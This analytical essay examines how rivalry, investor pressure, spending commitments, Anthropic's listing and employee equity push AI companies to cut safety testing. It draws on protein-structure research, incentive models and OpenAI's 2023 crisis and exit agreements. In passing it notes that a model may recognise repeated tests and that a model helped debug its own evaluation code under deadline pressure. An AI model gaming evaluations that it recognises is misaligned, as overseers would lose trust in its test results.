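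In a working-paper version of the study, Hill and Stein (2024) model a scientist who has started a project and must decide how long to let it mature. After m months, the project has quality Q(m), which rises towards 1 with ever smaller gains. The scientist chooses m to maximise

e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π·a + (1 − π)·b]

where r is the rate at which later rewards lose value, P is the project's potential, and π is the chance of finishing first. The first team receives a share a of the project's value and the second team a smaller share b. Waiting improves quality, but it delays the reward and lowers π.

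The best time to stop is when the percentage gain in quality from another month has fallen to r + h, where h is the percentage of expected credit that the scientist loses each month because a rival may finish first. Suppose that quality after m months, Q(m), is 1 − e^(−0.25m) and r is 1% a month. Without a rival, the scientist works for 13 months and reaches 96% of the possible quality. If competition from a rival makes h 3%, the scientist stops after 7.9 months, at 86%.

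The two pressures on AI developers enter this formula separately. A reward for finishing acts like a higher r, as it would in Gan's model. Competitive pressure is h, which disappears if there is no rival or if second place pays as well as first.

A project's potential, P, multiplies the whole payoff, so it doesn't directly affect the best time to stop. It affects the timing only because promising projects attract more rivals. Hill and Stein therefore predicted that scientists would rush the most promising projects the most, and that the work on them would be of the lowest quality.

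### Were the most promising proteins solved worst?

Testing this requires a measure of quality that does not depend on how important a project is. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, provides three. Resolution measures how fine a detail the experiment could pick out. R-free measures how well the scientist's model of the protein fits data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third measure is the share of the protein's bond angles that are physically implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined them into one index.

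They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as the protein's type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th, using only the first structure of each protein.

The results fit the prediction. The promising projects were 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race, an increase of about 60%. Scientists finished these projects about two and a half months faster, compared with a typical 1.8 years, and the projects' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The estimate for speed is less certain than the one for quality because the archive's dates leave out the months that scientists spend growing crystals before they collect data. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same senior scientist, the difference in quality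 remained, but the difference in speed was no longer significant.

Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could explain the effect. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the effect by only about 10%. But size does not capture everything that makes a protein difficult, so Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who worked on similar problems with less reason to be first.

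Structural genomics groups serve as a comparison. They are publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide range of proteins and share the results, and they publish journal papers on only a fifth of their structures. If promising proteins are harder to solve, these groups' structures of them should also be lower in quality.

| | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
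|---|---|---|
| Structures studied | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Published in a journal | 83% | 19% |
| In a known race | 8% | 3% |
| Time spent on promising projects, compared with unpromising ones | about 2.5 months less | about 2 months more |
| Quality of promising projects, compared with unpromising ones | 0.65 standard deviations lower | 0.26 lower |

Quality also fell in the structural genomics groups, but by less than half as much. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups publish some of their work and may feel some competition too.

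I find this comparison fairly convincing, though it isn't an experiment. Scientists chose which kind of group to join, and the structural genomics groups had larger teams and solved simpler proteins on average. They also faced fewer rivals, as the table shows, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of having fewer rivals from the effect of caring less about them.

Still, it suggests that competition works largely through personal reward. A rival team can take credit from scientists in either kind of group, but losing credit hurts scientists less when their jobs don't depend on it. In the formula, h shrinks when the gap between a and b shrinks, even if the rival remains.

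Structural biologists have tried to reduce both parts of h. Early on, once a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone, so the first team no longer had rivals. This custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. More recently, some journals have promised to treat a paper that comes second like one that comes first, which narrows the gap in reward between them.

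### Hurrying is not always cutting corners

One result in Hill and Stein's data fits their account less well. Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner than teams that were not, but the quality of their work was practically the same (0.018 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028).

Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, but the archive records only actual rivals, so a scientist who rushed because of an imaginary competitor counts as not having raced. This is plausible, and it would hide some of competition's effect on quality. However, it would tend to hide the effect on speed as well, and that effect is clearly visible. This suggests to me that competition affects how fast people work more than how well they work.

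A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on something similar, and told the others that this was unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, about a third less than the 17 months the others expected, but the score for the checks they planned was only 3.4% lower. The drop was 5% to 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment.

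Because rivals were assigned at random, this is the study's clearest evidence that competition itself makes people hurry. Hill and Stein extended the survey to other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them. But the project was imaginary, fewer than one in ten of those contacted responded, and scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip a check.

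The survey also measured only *whether* people would do each check. A scientist could plan to do all of them but spend half as long on each. This could also happen at an AI company, where a list of completed tests would look the same whether the testers had three weeks or three days.

### What did the rushing cost?

Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion improving rushed structures since the archive opened in 1971. Improving a structure is expensive because it usually takes new crystals and a new experiment, so the second team has to repeat most of the first team's work. Later work recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

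The range is wide because it depends on what counts as a repair. The low figure counts only the 18,963 repeated structures that improved on the original, at $80,000 each. The high figure counts all 54,816 repeated structures, whether or not they were better, at $160,000 each, so I would put little weight on it. Even the low figure assumes that nobody would have redone these proteins without the original rush, although some scientists would surely have returned to them as methods improved. Hill and Stein present the estimate only as an order of magnitude.

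### What carries over to AI companies?

Hill and Stein name three conditions for finding the same pattern in another field. People must agree on which projects are promising, coming second must carry a significant penalty, and more time must reliably produce better work. AI companies seem to meet the first two, since they build similar flagship models for many of the same customers. They meet the third only in part. Extra weeks of testing do find faults, but running the same tests for longer may add little if the model recognises them, so competition would do less damage by cutting that testing short.

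Other differences make the size of the effect hard to carry over:

- **Repair.** A developer can often change a released model within days, while a better protein structure takes years. This makes some early releases cheaper to fix, but a patch cannot undo harm that a model has already done.
- **Who gets hurt.** In the race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Rushed protein structures mostly cost other scientists time and money. Neither study measured how people behave when their haste could endanger the public.
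- **Who decides.** A player or a senior scientist can decide alone. An AI company has safety staff who may object and investors who may push the other way.

Nobody can yet repeat Hill and Stein's study with AI models, because there is no equivalent of the protein archive. Such an archive would need to measure the safety of every release in the same way, including releases from companies under little competitive pressure. System cards do not do this, because developers largely choose their own tests and change them from one model to the next.

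I think the evidence supports the claim that competition makes people cut corners, but it doesn't establish by how much. People hurry when they believe a rival is close, and their work probably suffers somewhat. We don't know how much AI developers' testing suffers.

The protein study is more useful for thinking about pay. Scientists rush because they are rewarded for being first, an incentive that depends on both the rival and the reward. Suppose an AI employee's shares will gain value only if the company launches before its competitor. Making the competitor wait or paying the employee in some other way would remove this incentive. If the employee had a bonus for launching by a fixed date, making the competitor wait would not help.

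## How do investors, spending commitments and share listings press for early release?

An AI company with no rivals would still lose money by waiting. A model it has paid to train earns nothing until customers can use it. The company has also rented computing power on contracts with fixed payment dates, and its investors have bought shares at a price based on expectations of fast growth. All of this raises C, the weekly cost of delay in the stopping rule. In the worked example, each doubling of C shortens testing by 2.8 weeks.

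Anthropic's stock market listing allows a rough estimate of these costs. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company's finances and risks to future shareholders. It published the prospectus on 26 October, added third-quarter results a week later, and began trading on 19 November. The results come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the figures for cash and near-term bills from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and the amount raised from NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

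| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0bn |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57bn |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | $132bn |
| Spending commitments due within 12 months | $70bn |
| All spending commitments | $895bn |
| Raised in November (listing $81.3bn, private sale $26bn) | $107bn |

Anthropic's operating loss includes a $2bn non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, the company would probably have made an operating profit. It had made a profit of $974m in the previous quarter. The spending commitments are much larger than anything else in the table, and almost all of them are for computing.

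### How do these costs push a launch forward?

Companies have a reason to hurry a launch because it starts bringing in income. Money already spent on training is not itself a reason, since it is gone whichever day the company launches. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That figure overstates how much revenue a delay would lose, because many customers move from one Claude model to the next and would have kept paying for the old one.

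Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. The company took in about $1.3bn a week in the third quarter, so each week of delay would cost it about $130m in sales, and a 90-day delay about $1.7bn.

Computing contracts make lost sales more dangerous. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5bn with Google, $110bn with Amazon and $44.9bn with Microsoft, and it owes most of this even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, many of whom can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

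How much a delay hurts a company therefore depends on whether it has too much computing power or too little. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it had booked too little for its customers and spent $5bn on expensive short-term capacity. If it had held back a new model then, users of the older models would have kept the machines busy. The pressure to launch would be much stronger in a year when Anthropic had booked too much.

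Shareholders may lose far more from a delay than the company loses in sales. Before the listing, Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on forecast revenue of $190bn to $200bn for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That revenue is nearly three times the third quarter's pace. If a 90-day delay pushed back all of a company's future profits by a quarter, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would lose about 2.4% of its value. A company worth $1 trillion would lose $24bn, or 14 times the lost sales in the example above. Holding back one model would rarely delay all future profits, so the loss should be smaller, but it could still be several times the lost sales.

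Some evidence suggests that investors react to talk of slowing down. AI shares fell sharply in September after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Investors may have feared slower growth, but they may equally have been frightened to hear that the people building the technology thought it dangerous.

### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

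Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that boards should ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The model would show which computing bills continue, what the company owes customers, and what happens to cash and pay. Sharma wants boards to learn from this whether using a safeguard would set off a financial crisis.

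The published figures allow a crude version of this test, and Anthropic passes it easily. The company's revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.5bn in the third quarter. Its cash at the end of September would have covered almost two years of costs at that rate with no revenue. If one model were delayed, the others would remain on sale. Even if the delay eliminated a whole quarter's revenue growth ($5.4bn between the second and third quarters), the loss would equal 4% of the company's cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of the year and still had most of the money it had ever raised.

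Repeated delays would be harder to afford. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895bn in spending commitments is about $90bn a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68bn a year. Anthropic can get out of some of the contracts. For example, either side can cancel its deal with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5bn, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. But Anthropic can't pay for the rest without growing, and it expects that growth to come from new models.

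The $107bn that Anthropic raised in November could pay for long delays to its releases. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the money strengthened the company's resolve, and he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. But delays will become no easier to afford if the company uses each round of funding to take on larger fixed bills. Its purchase commitments, which make up part of the $895bn, rose from $55bn at the end of 2025 to $314bn by the autumn, and it plans to spend another $125bn to $150bn on Google's chips.

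### What did Anthropic tell investors about delay?

Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that being at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. The company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its financial returns unclear. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Only this last point is about competition, because even a company with no rivals would have to divide its money between safety and growth.

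CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The company also said that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Before the listing, it postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. This shows that Anthropic will accept a delay while preparing to sell shares, but it is weak evidence that the company would give up income for public safety, because a stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a danger.

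Enforcing rules on customers is a safeguard that costs Anthropic revenue. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7bn to $2.3bn of $33.2bn, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, so it earns more when enforcement is slow, whether or not it has a rival.

None of these statements is a reliable guide to what Anthropic will do. Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of, partly because disclosure limits their liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, as the Columbia law professor John Coffee explained in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. A company selling shares also has a reason to sound less willing to sacrifice profit than it is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did this, playing down both the danger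 and how much it would give up for safety. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, which was meant for the public as well as shareholders, makes the company sound more willing to sacrifice profit.

### Do OpenAI and Google face the same pressure?

OpenAI filed its own listing papers in June. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would no longer list in 2026, because the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Safety may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Some sceptics thought both companies had financial reasons to wait, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot apply the 90-day test to it.

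Later in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That month Anthropic, which was still preparing to list its shares, released Claude Opus 5.5 only ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The two decisions are hard to compare, so they don't show that the planned listing made the difference. OpenAI had found that its model fell short of its standards, and there is no sign that Anthropic had found the same of Opus 5.5. Anthropic said Amodei's call was about future models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic also had a competitive motive, since the release was a response to OpenAI's success with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had investors to consider too, since it was raising private money in November.

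Google can pay for AI out of its advertising and cloud businesses, so a late Gemini model would not put it at risk of default. Anthropic, by contrast, gets nearly all its revenue from AI. Google's shareholders still want growth from what it spends on AI, and in June it announced plans to raise $80bn for its expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Comparing Google with Anthropic and OpenAI could help separate financial pressure from competition, which is much the same for all three. If fear of running out of money is a large cause of early release, Google should test its models for longer than the other two do.

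Google also has a financial interest in how quickly Anthropic releases models. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, compete with it and resell its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Their sales channels brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. A successful Anthropic launch therefore earns them money in several ways, even if it takes some customers from their own models.

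### Does a listing make haste worse?

Anthropic signed many of its computing contracts before the listing, and its private investors also wanted growth. The listing adds a public share price and quarterly results that analysts try to forecast. If the company makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, "the stock price will react", the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR, and investors will have reason to pressure the company.

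Investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, who keep 50.1% of the votes. As a public benefit corporation, the company may also legally weigh its mission against profit. Investor pressure would therefore have to come through the share price, since a low price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading but closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

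Research on other industries suggests that financial targets can damage safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher workplace injury rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to the target may have reached it partly by working people harder or spending less on safety. This explanation is likelier than general mismanagement, because badly run firms should tend to miss forecasts.

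Studies of debt and executive pay show similar patterns. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) linked heavier borrowing to more product recalls. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) linked more recalls to paying chief executives more in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero. This evidence is weaker because firms that borrow heavily or pay in options may differ in other ways, and because recalls depend on a firm's willingness to admit a fault as well as on the fault itself.

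If AI companies behave like the firms in Caskey and Ozel's study, they are likely to cut testing most in quarters when they are just short of a forecast. Charging customers by use may weaken this effect. A carmaker can meet a forecast by shipping a large batch in the last week of the quarter, but a model launched that week adds only a week of extra use, worth $130m in the example above, or less than 1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. A launch early in the quarter adds far more revenue. Companies could therefore launch weeks earlier to meet analysts' forecasts without an obvious rush at the end of each quarter.

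### Don't shareholders also lose from a disaster?

Shareholders have good reason to want careful testing, because a faulty model can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) notes that Anthropic warned it may have to withdraw or retrain released models "at significant expense". Anthropic also told investors that it expects the market to reward safe and reliable systems.

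The stopping rule can show how far this protects the public. Suppose, as before, that an untested model has a 20% chance of a serious fault and that k is 0.25. Using the earlier estimate that a delay pushes back all future profits, each week costs shareholders 0.18% of the company's value. How long they want testing to last then depends on how much of that value a serious fault would destroy:

| Loss to shareholders from a serious fault | Weeks of testing they would want | Risk left |
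|---|---|---|
| 5% of the company's value | 1.2 | 15% |
| 20% | 6.8 | 4% |
| All of it | 13.2 | 0.7% |

A trillion-dollar valuation is not in itself a reason to expect haste, because a company worth twice as much loses twice as much from a week's delay but also twice as much from a disaster. Shareholders want too little testing when they expect a fault to cost them little, either because the harm falls on other people or because they think customers will soon forget it.

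Investors who hold shares across the industry may be more patient than the founders of any one company. Axios expects most large investors to hold shares across the big AI companies. Such investors gain little when Anthropic takes a customer from Google, but an accident at either company could hurt both. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could damage its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These investors would have less reason to want the companies to race, though they would still want growth.

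Even the most cautious shareholders want only so much testing, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a fault in a model from a $1 trillion company would do $10 trillion of damage. The shareholders would want 13 weeks of testing, since they would lose the full $1 trillion if the model were released with the fault. If they took all $10 trillion of damage into account, they would want 22 weeks.

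## How do deadlines, bonuses and shares affect what AI staff decide?

Employees, not shareholders, run the tests and decide what counts as a pass. Most employees own shares too, but they also have managers to please, deadlines to meet and careers to protect, so a company whose owners want careful testing may still get hurried work.

### Why can rewarding speed reduce care?

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewards for finishing on time can lead to less careful work even without competition. They consider an employer who wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one. In one example, a homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but attention to detail is much harder to judge. Home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue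 that owners are right to leave out the bonus, because the builder would earn it by taking less care.

Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between shipping a model and checking it. The value of her work is the hours spent shipping multiplied by the hours spent checking, so an unchecked model is worth nothing. If she splits her time equally, the value is 20 × 20 = 400.

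Now the company offers the engineer a small bonus for progress towards shipping. Every hour she spends checking reduces her bonus, so she stops checking. She may also work longer, but 45 hours of shipping and none of checking is worth 45 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus would only make her work harder on shipping. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the company can measure shipping perfectly and the engineer responds strongly to money.

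This extreme result depends on the engineer having no preference between the two tasks. Most people take some pride in careful work and would keep doing some of it. For that case, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus, which in simplified notation is

bonus = (B₁ − m·B₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on shipping, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on checking. The number m is how much checking the worker gives up for each extra unit of shipping. R grows with the errors in measuring shipping and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, and is zero if the measurement is perfect.

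Suppose B₁ is 1, m is 0.5 and R is zero. If checking is worth as much as shipping, the best bonus is 0.5. If checking is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than that, the company would do better to discourage shipping. A bonus that suits a harmless product can therefore be a mistake for a dangerous one, because each lost hour of checking matters more.

Promotions and praise work the same way as cash. Colleagues can see who launched a model but not the accidents a careful tester prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give measurable and unmeasurable work to different people, and AI companies with separate safety teams partly do this. The separation protects testing only if the safety team's pay and promotions don't depend on the launch.

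### Why might staff hide a shortcut instead of asking for time?

A manager who knew that a team had skipped a check could order the team to do it, but the team may not admit skipping it. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the professional society INFORMS, describes developers who were late with the software for a new factory. They chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as they expected, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

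In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modelled developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline would hurt their careers. In the model, two developers report to the same manager, and each has a probability p of getting a deadline that she can't meet with good work. She can then ask for more time or take a shortcut that the manager won't detect.

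A developer who asks for more time damages her reputation and loses C, but only if her colleague appears to be on time. Shortcuts make the product worse, so each developer loses Q₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and Q₂ if both do. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested the theory with C = 4, Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 3.

Suppose a developer has an impossible deadline and expects her colleague to be honest. If a share p of deadlines are impossible, her colleague will be on time with probability 1 − p, so she expects to lose 4(1 − p) by asking for more time and 2 by taking a shortcut. If only 20% of deadlines are impossible, asking loses her 3.2 on average, and she takes the shortcut. If 80% are, asking loses her only 0.8, because her colleague is probably late too. She asks for more time when p reaches 1 − Q₁/C, where Q₁ is the loss from a shortcut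 and C is the loss from asking when her colleague is on time. Here that threshold is 50%.

Adding slack to a schedule may not reduce shortcuts, because it makes anyone who misses a deadline look worse, even though fewer deadlines are impossible to meet without shortcuts. If slack lowers the chance of an impossible deadline from 40% to 20%, developers take half as many shortcuts. If it lowers the chance from 60% to 40%, they may go from taking none to taking one whenever they are short of time. Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so tight that people often miss them, and that they should base their plans on separate, more generous estimates.

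Even then, a developer will be honest only if she trusts her colleague to be honest too. Suppose 90% of deadlines are impossible, but she expects her colleague to hide it when they can't meet one. She then loses 5.8 by asking for more time and 2.9 by taking a shortcut, so she hides the problem too. Tight deadlines make it possible for both developers to be honest, but they don't ensure it.

Basten and colleagues tested this on German software students. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between abstract options for money. In the second, 124 students built simple web pages. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

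| Experiment | Impossible deadlines | Students asked for time when the deadline was impossible | Shortcuts as a share of all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Web pages | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| | 90% | 60% | 36% |

In the web page experiment, students took shortcuts on 26% of all deadlines, and this rose to 36% when impossible deadlines were twice as common. Basten and colleagues still conclude that time pressure can help quality, because students facing an impossible deadline were somewhat more honest when such deadlines were common. But a company cares about the total number of shortcuts, which increased because students faced impossible deadlines more often.

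The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the main test treats every decision as independent, although each student made many. When Basten and colleagues compared pairs of students, the trend was clear in the second half of the first experiment but not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.173). These results are poor support for setting impossible deadlines on purpose.

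The experiments support Austin's starting point. Students met about 40% of impossible deadlines with a hidden shortcut, although they knew it would cost their partner money. But they were playing for about €20 at most, and the researchers set the penalty for being late. How much an AI engineer fears asking for another week depends on the company, and probably on how often it has delayed launches before. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may have made it easier for engineers there to ask for more time.

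People testing an AI model can take many shortcuts that managers can't see. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff had relied heavily on the model to debug its own tests, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams on short timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand in the software that measures whether a model is dangerous. Outsiders couldn't tell from the scores that this had happened. Anthropic didn't explain in the system card why time was short, so it is unclear whether competition or financial rewards caused the deadline pressure.

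### What do AI companies pay their staff for?

Much of an AI employee's pay comes in shares. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* carried a Wall Street Journal analysis of figures OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5m per employee across a workforce of roughly 4,000. After adjusting for inflation, this was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. Total stock pay equalled 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with about 6% at the other companies.

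Competition for staff drove up some of this pay. In 2025 Meta offered researchers at other companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. That August, OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some worth millions. It later dropped a rule that employees had to work there for six months before any of their shares vested. A law that made rivals delay launches would not stop them from bidding for each other's researchers.

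Neither change clearly rewards staff for rushing. The Journal did not report that the bonuses depended on a launch, and they seem to have been meant to stop people leaving. Ending the six-month wait may even have made it easier for new employees to object, because under the old rule someone who resigned in the fifth month over a rushed test would have left with no shares.

Safety staff receive shares too. OpenAI advertised for a "Head of Preparedness", a senior job focused on the risks of AI, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The person responsible for identifying reasons to delay a release therefore also gains when the company's value rises.

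Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14bn by June 2026. In August, OpenAI bought back $7bn of shares from employees, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026).

Anthropic's listing in November created far more wealth, at least on paper. Its employees held about $232bn of equity at the listing price, an average of roughly $44m each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, but individual gains varied widely. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that someone who received options on $1m of stock in 2024 would have about $66m once the options vested, while people who joined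 later gained much less.

Estimates of how many employees became rich also vary. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 96% of the staff hold more than $1m. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1m in vested shares. The firms measured different things, and both relied on models because the prospectus doesn't list individual holdings.

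These holdings give employees a personal interest in the launch date. If a delay pushes back all of a company's future profits, as in the earlier estimate for shareholders, an employee with $44m of shares loses about $80,000 a week, or about $1m over 90 days. Delaying one model would usually cost less, but few employees in any industry stand to gain or lose this much money from a decision their own team can influence.

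Anthropic's leaders appear to see the danger that large financial rewards could weaken employees' commitment to safety. Amodei has reportedly worried that such rewards make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company has been asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted saying they would not be happy. The question probably does little to identify committed candidates, since some pay more than $4,000 for coaching and can rehearse an answer.

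Anthropic's seven founders each hold shares worth more than $20bn. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with about $4bn. A founder who wants to give more to charity also has a reason to want a higher share price.

The same applies to employees who use Anthropic's matching scheme. Staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, with a one-for-one match. If an early employee with $10m in vested shares pledges half, the employee keeps $5m and charities get $20m. A 10% fall in the share price then costs the employee $500,000 instead of $1m, but costs the charities $2m. Pledges make staff less likely to hurry out of greed, but they could make a generous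 person care more about the share price.

### Did money drive the 2023 revolt at OpenAI?

People can have money at stake without it changing their decision. More convincing evidence that it did would be a contract that rewarded one choice, a message in which someone gave money as a reason, or a pattern in which people with more money at stake chose differently from those with less.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

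When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86bn. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. Employees who hoped to sell therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back.

It is much harder to show that this was why they signed. The board had given little explanation for dismissing Altman, and many employees were loyal to him or feared that the company would collapse. Some probably signed because their colleagues were signing. Concern for safety evidently didn't stop people from signing. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted days earlier to dismiss Altman, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who resigned the following year and warned that no leading AI company was ready for the systems it was trying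 to build.

Comparing employees by how much stock they expected to sell could help separate these motives. If money mattered most, those with large holdings should have signed sooner than recent hires with nothing to sell. But about 91% of the staff signed, which leaves few non-signers to compare, and the comparison would need OpenAI's records of how much stock each person held. The share sale gave employees a motive to sign, but present evidence doesn't show how many acted on it.

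Competition also played a part, because Microsoft offered the staff jobs and promised to match their pay. Their threat to leave would have been less credible if no other company had been willing to hire almost all of them.

The board is the last internal check on the chief executive and can reverse a decision to launch, so the 2023 dispute matters for early release even though it was not about whether to release a particular model. Directors who remember it may hesitate to block a launch if employees expect to sell shares soon afterwards.

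### What did OpenAI's exit agreements do?

OpenAI's exit agreements are stronger evidence, because they explicitly tied money to behaviour. From at least 2019, the company required departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned and which often made up most of their pay.

The practice became public in May 2024, after researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details with a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

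The threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. An employee who left because of a rushed test would have had to risk a large part of their savings to warn the public. The secrecy clause also made it hard for outsiders to know that former employees had a financial reason to keep quiet, which probably helped the practice last five years.

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff used their shares to discourage criticism. The agreements aren't evidence that any model was released early, because they applied to people who no longer had a say in launches. They probably affected testing indirectly. Even without a rival, executives have less reason to wait for better evidence when the people who know how weak it is can't talk about it.

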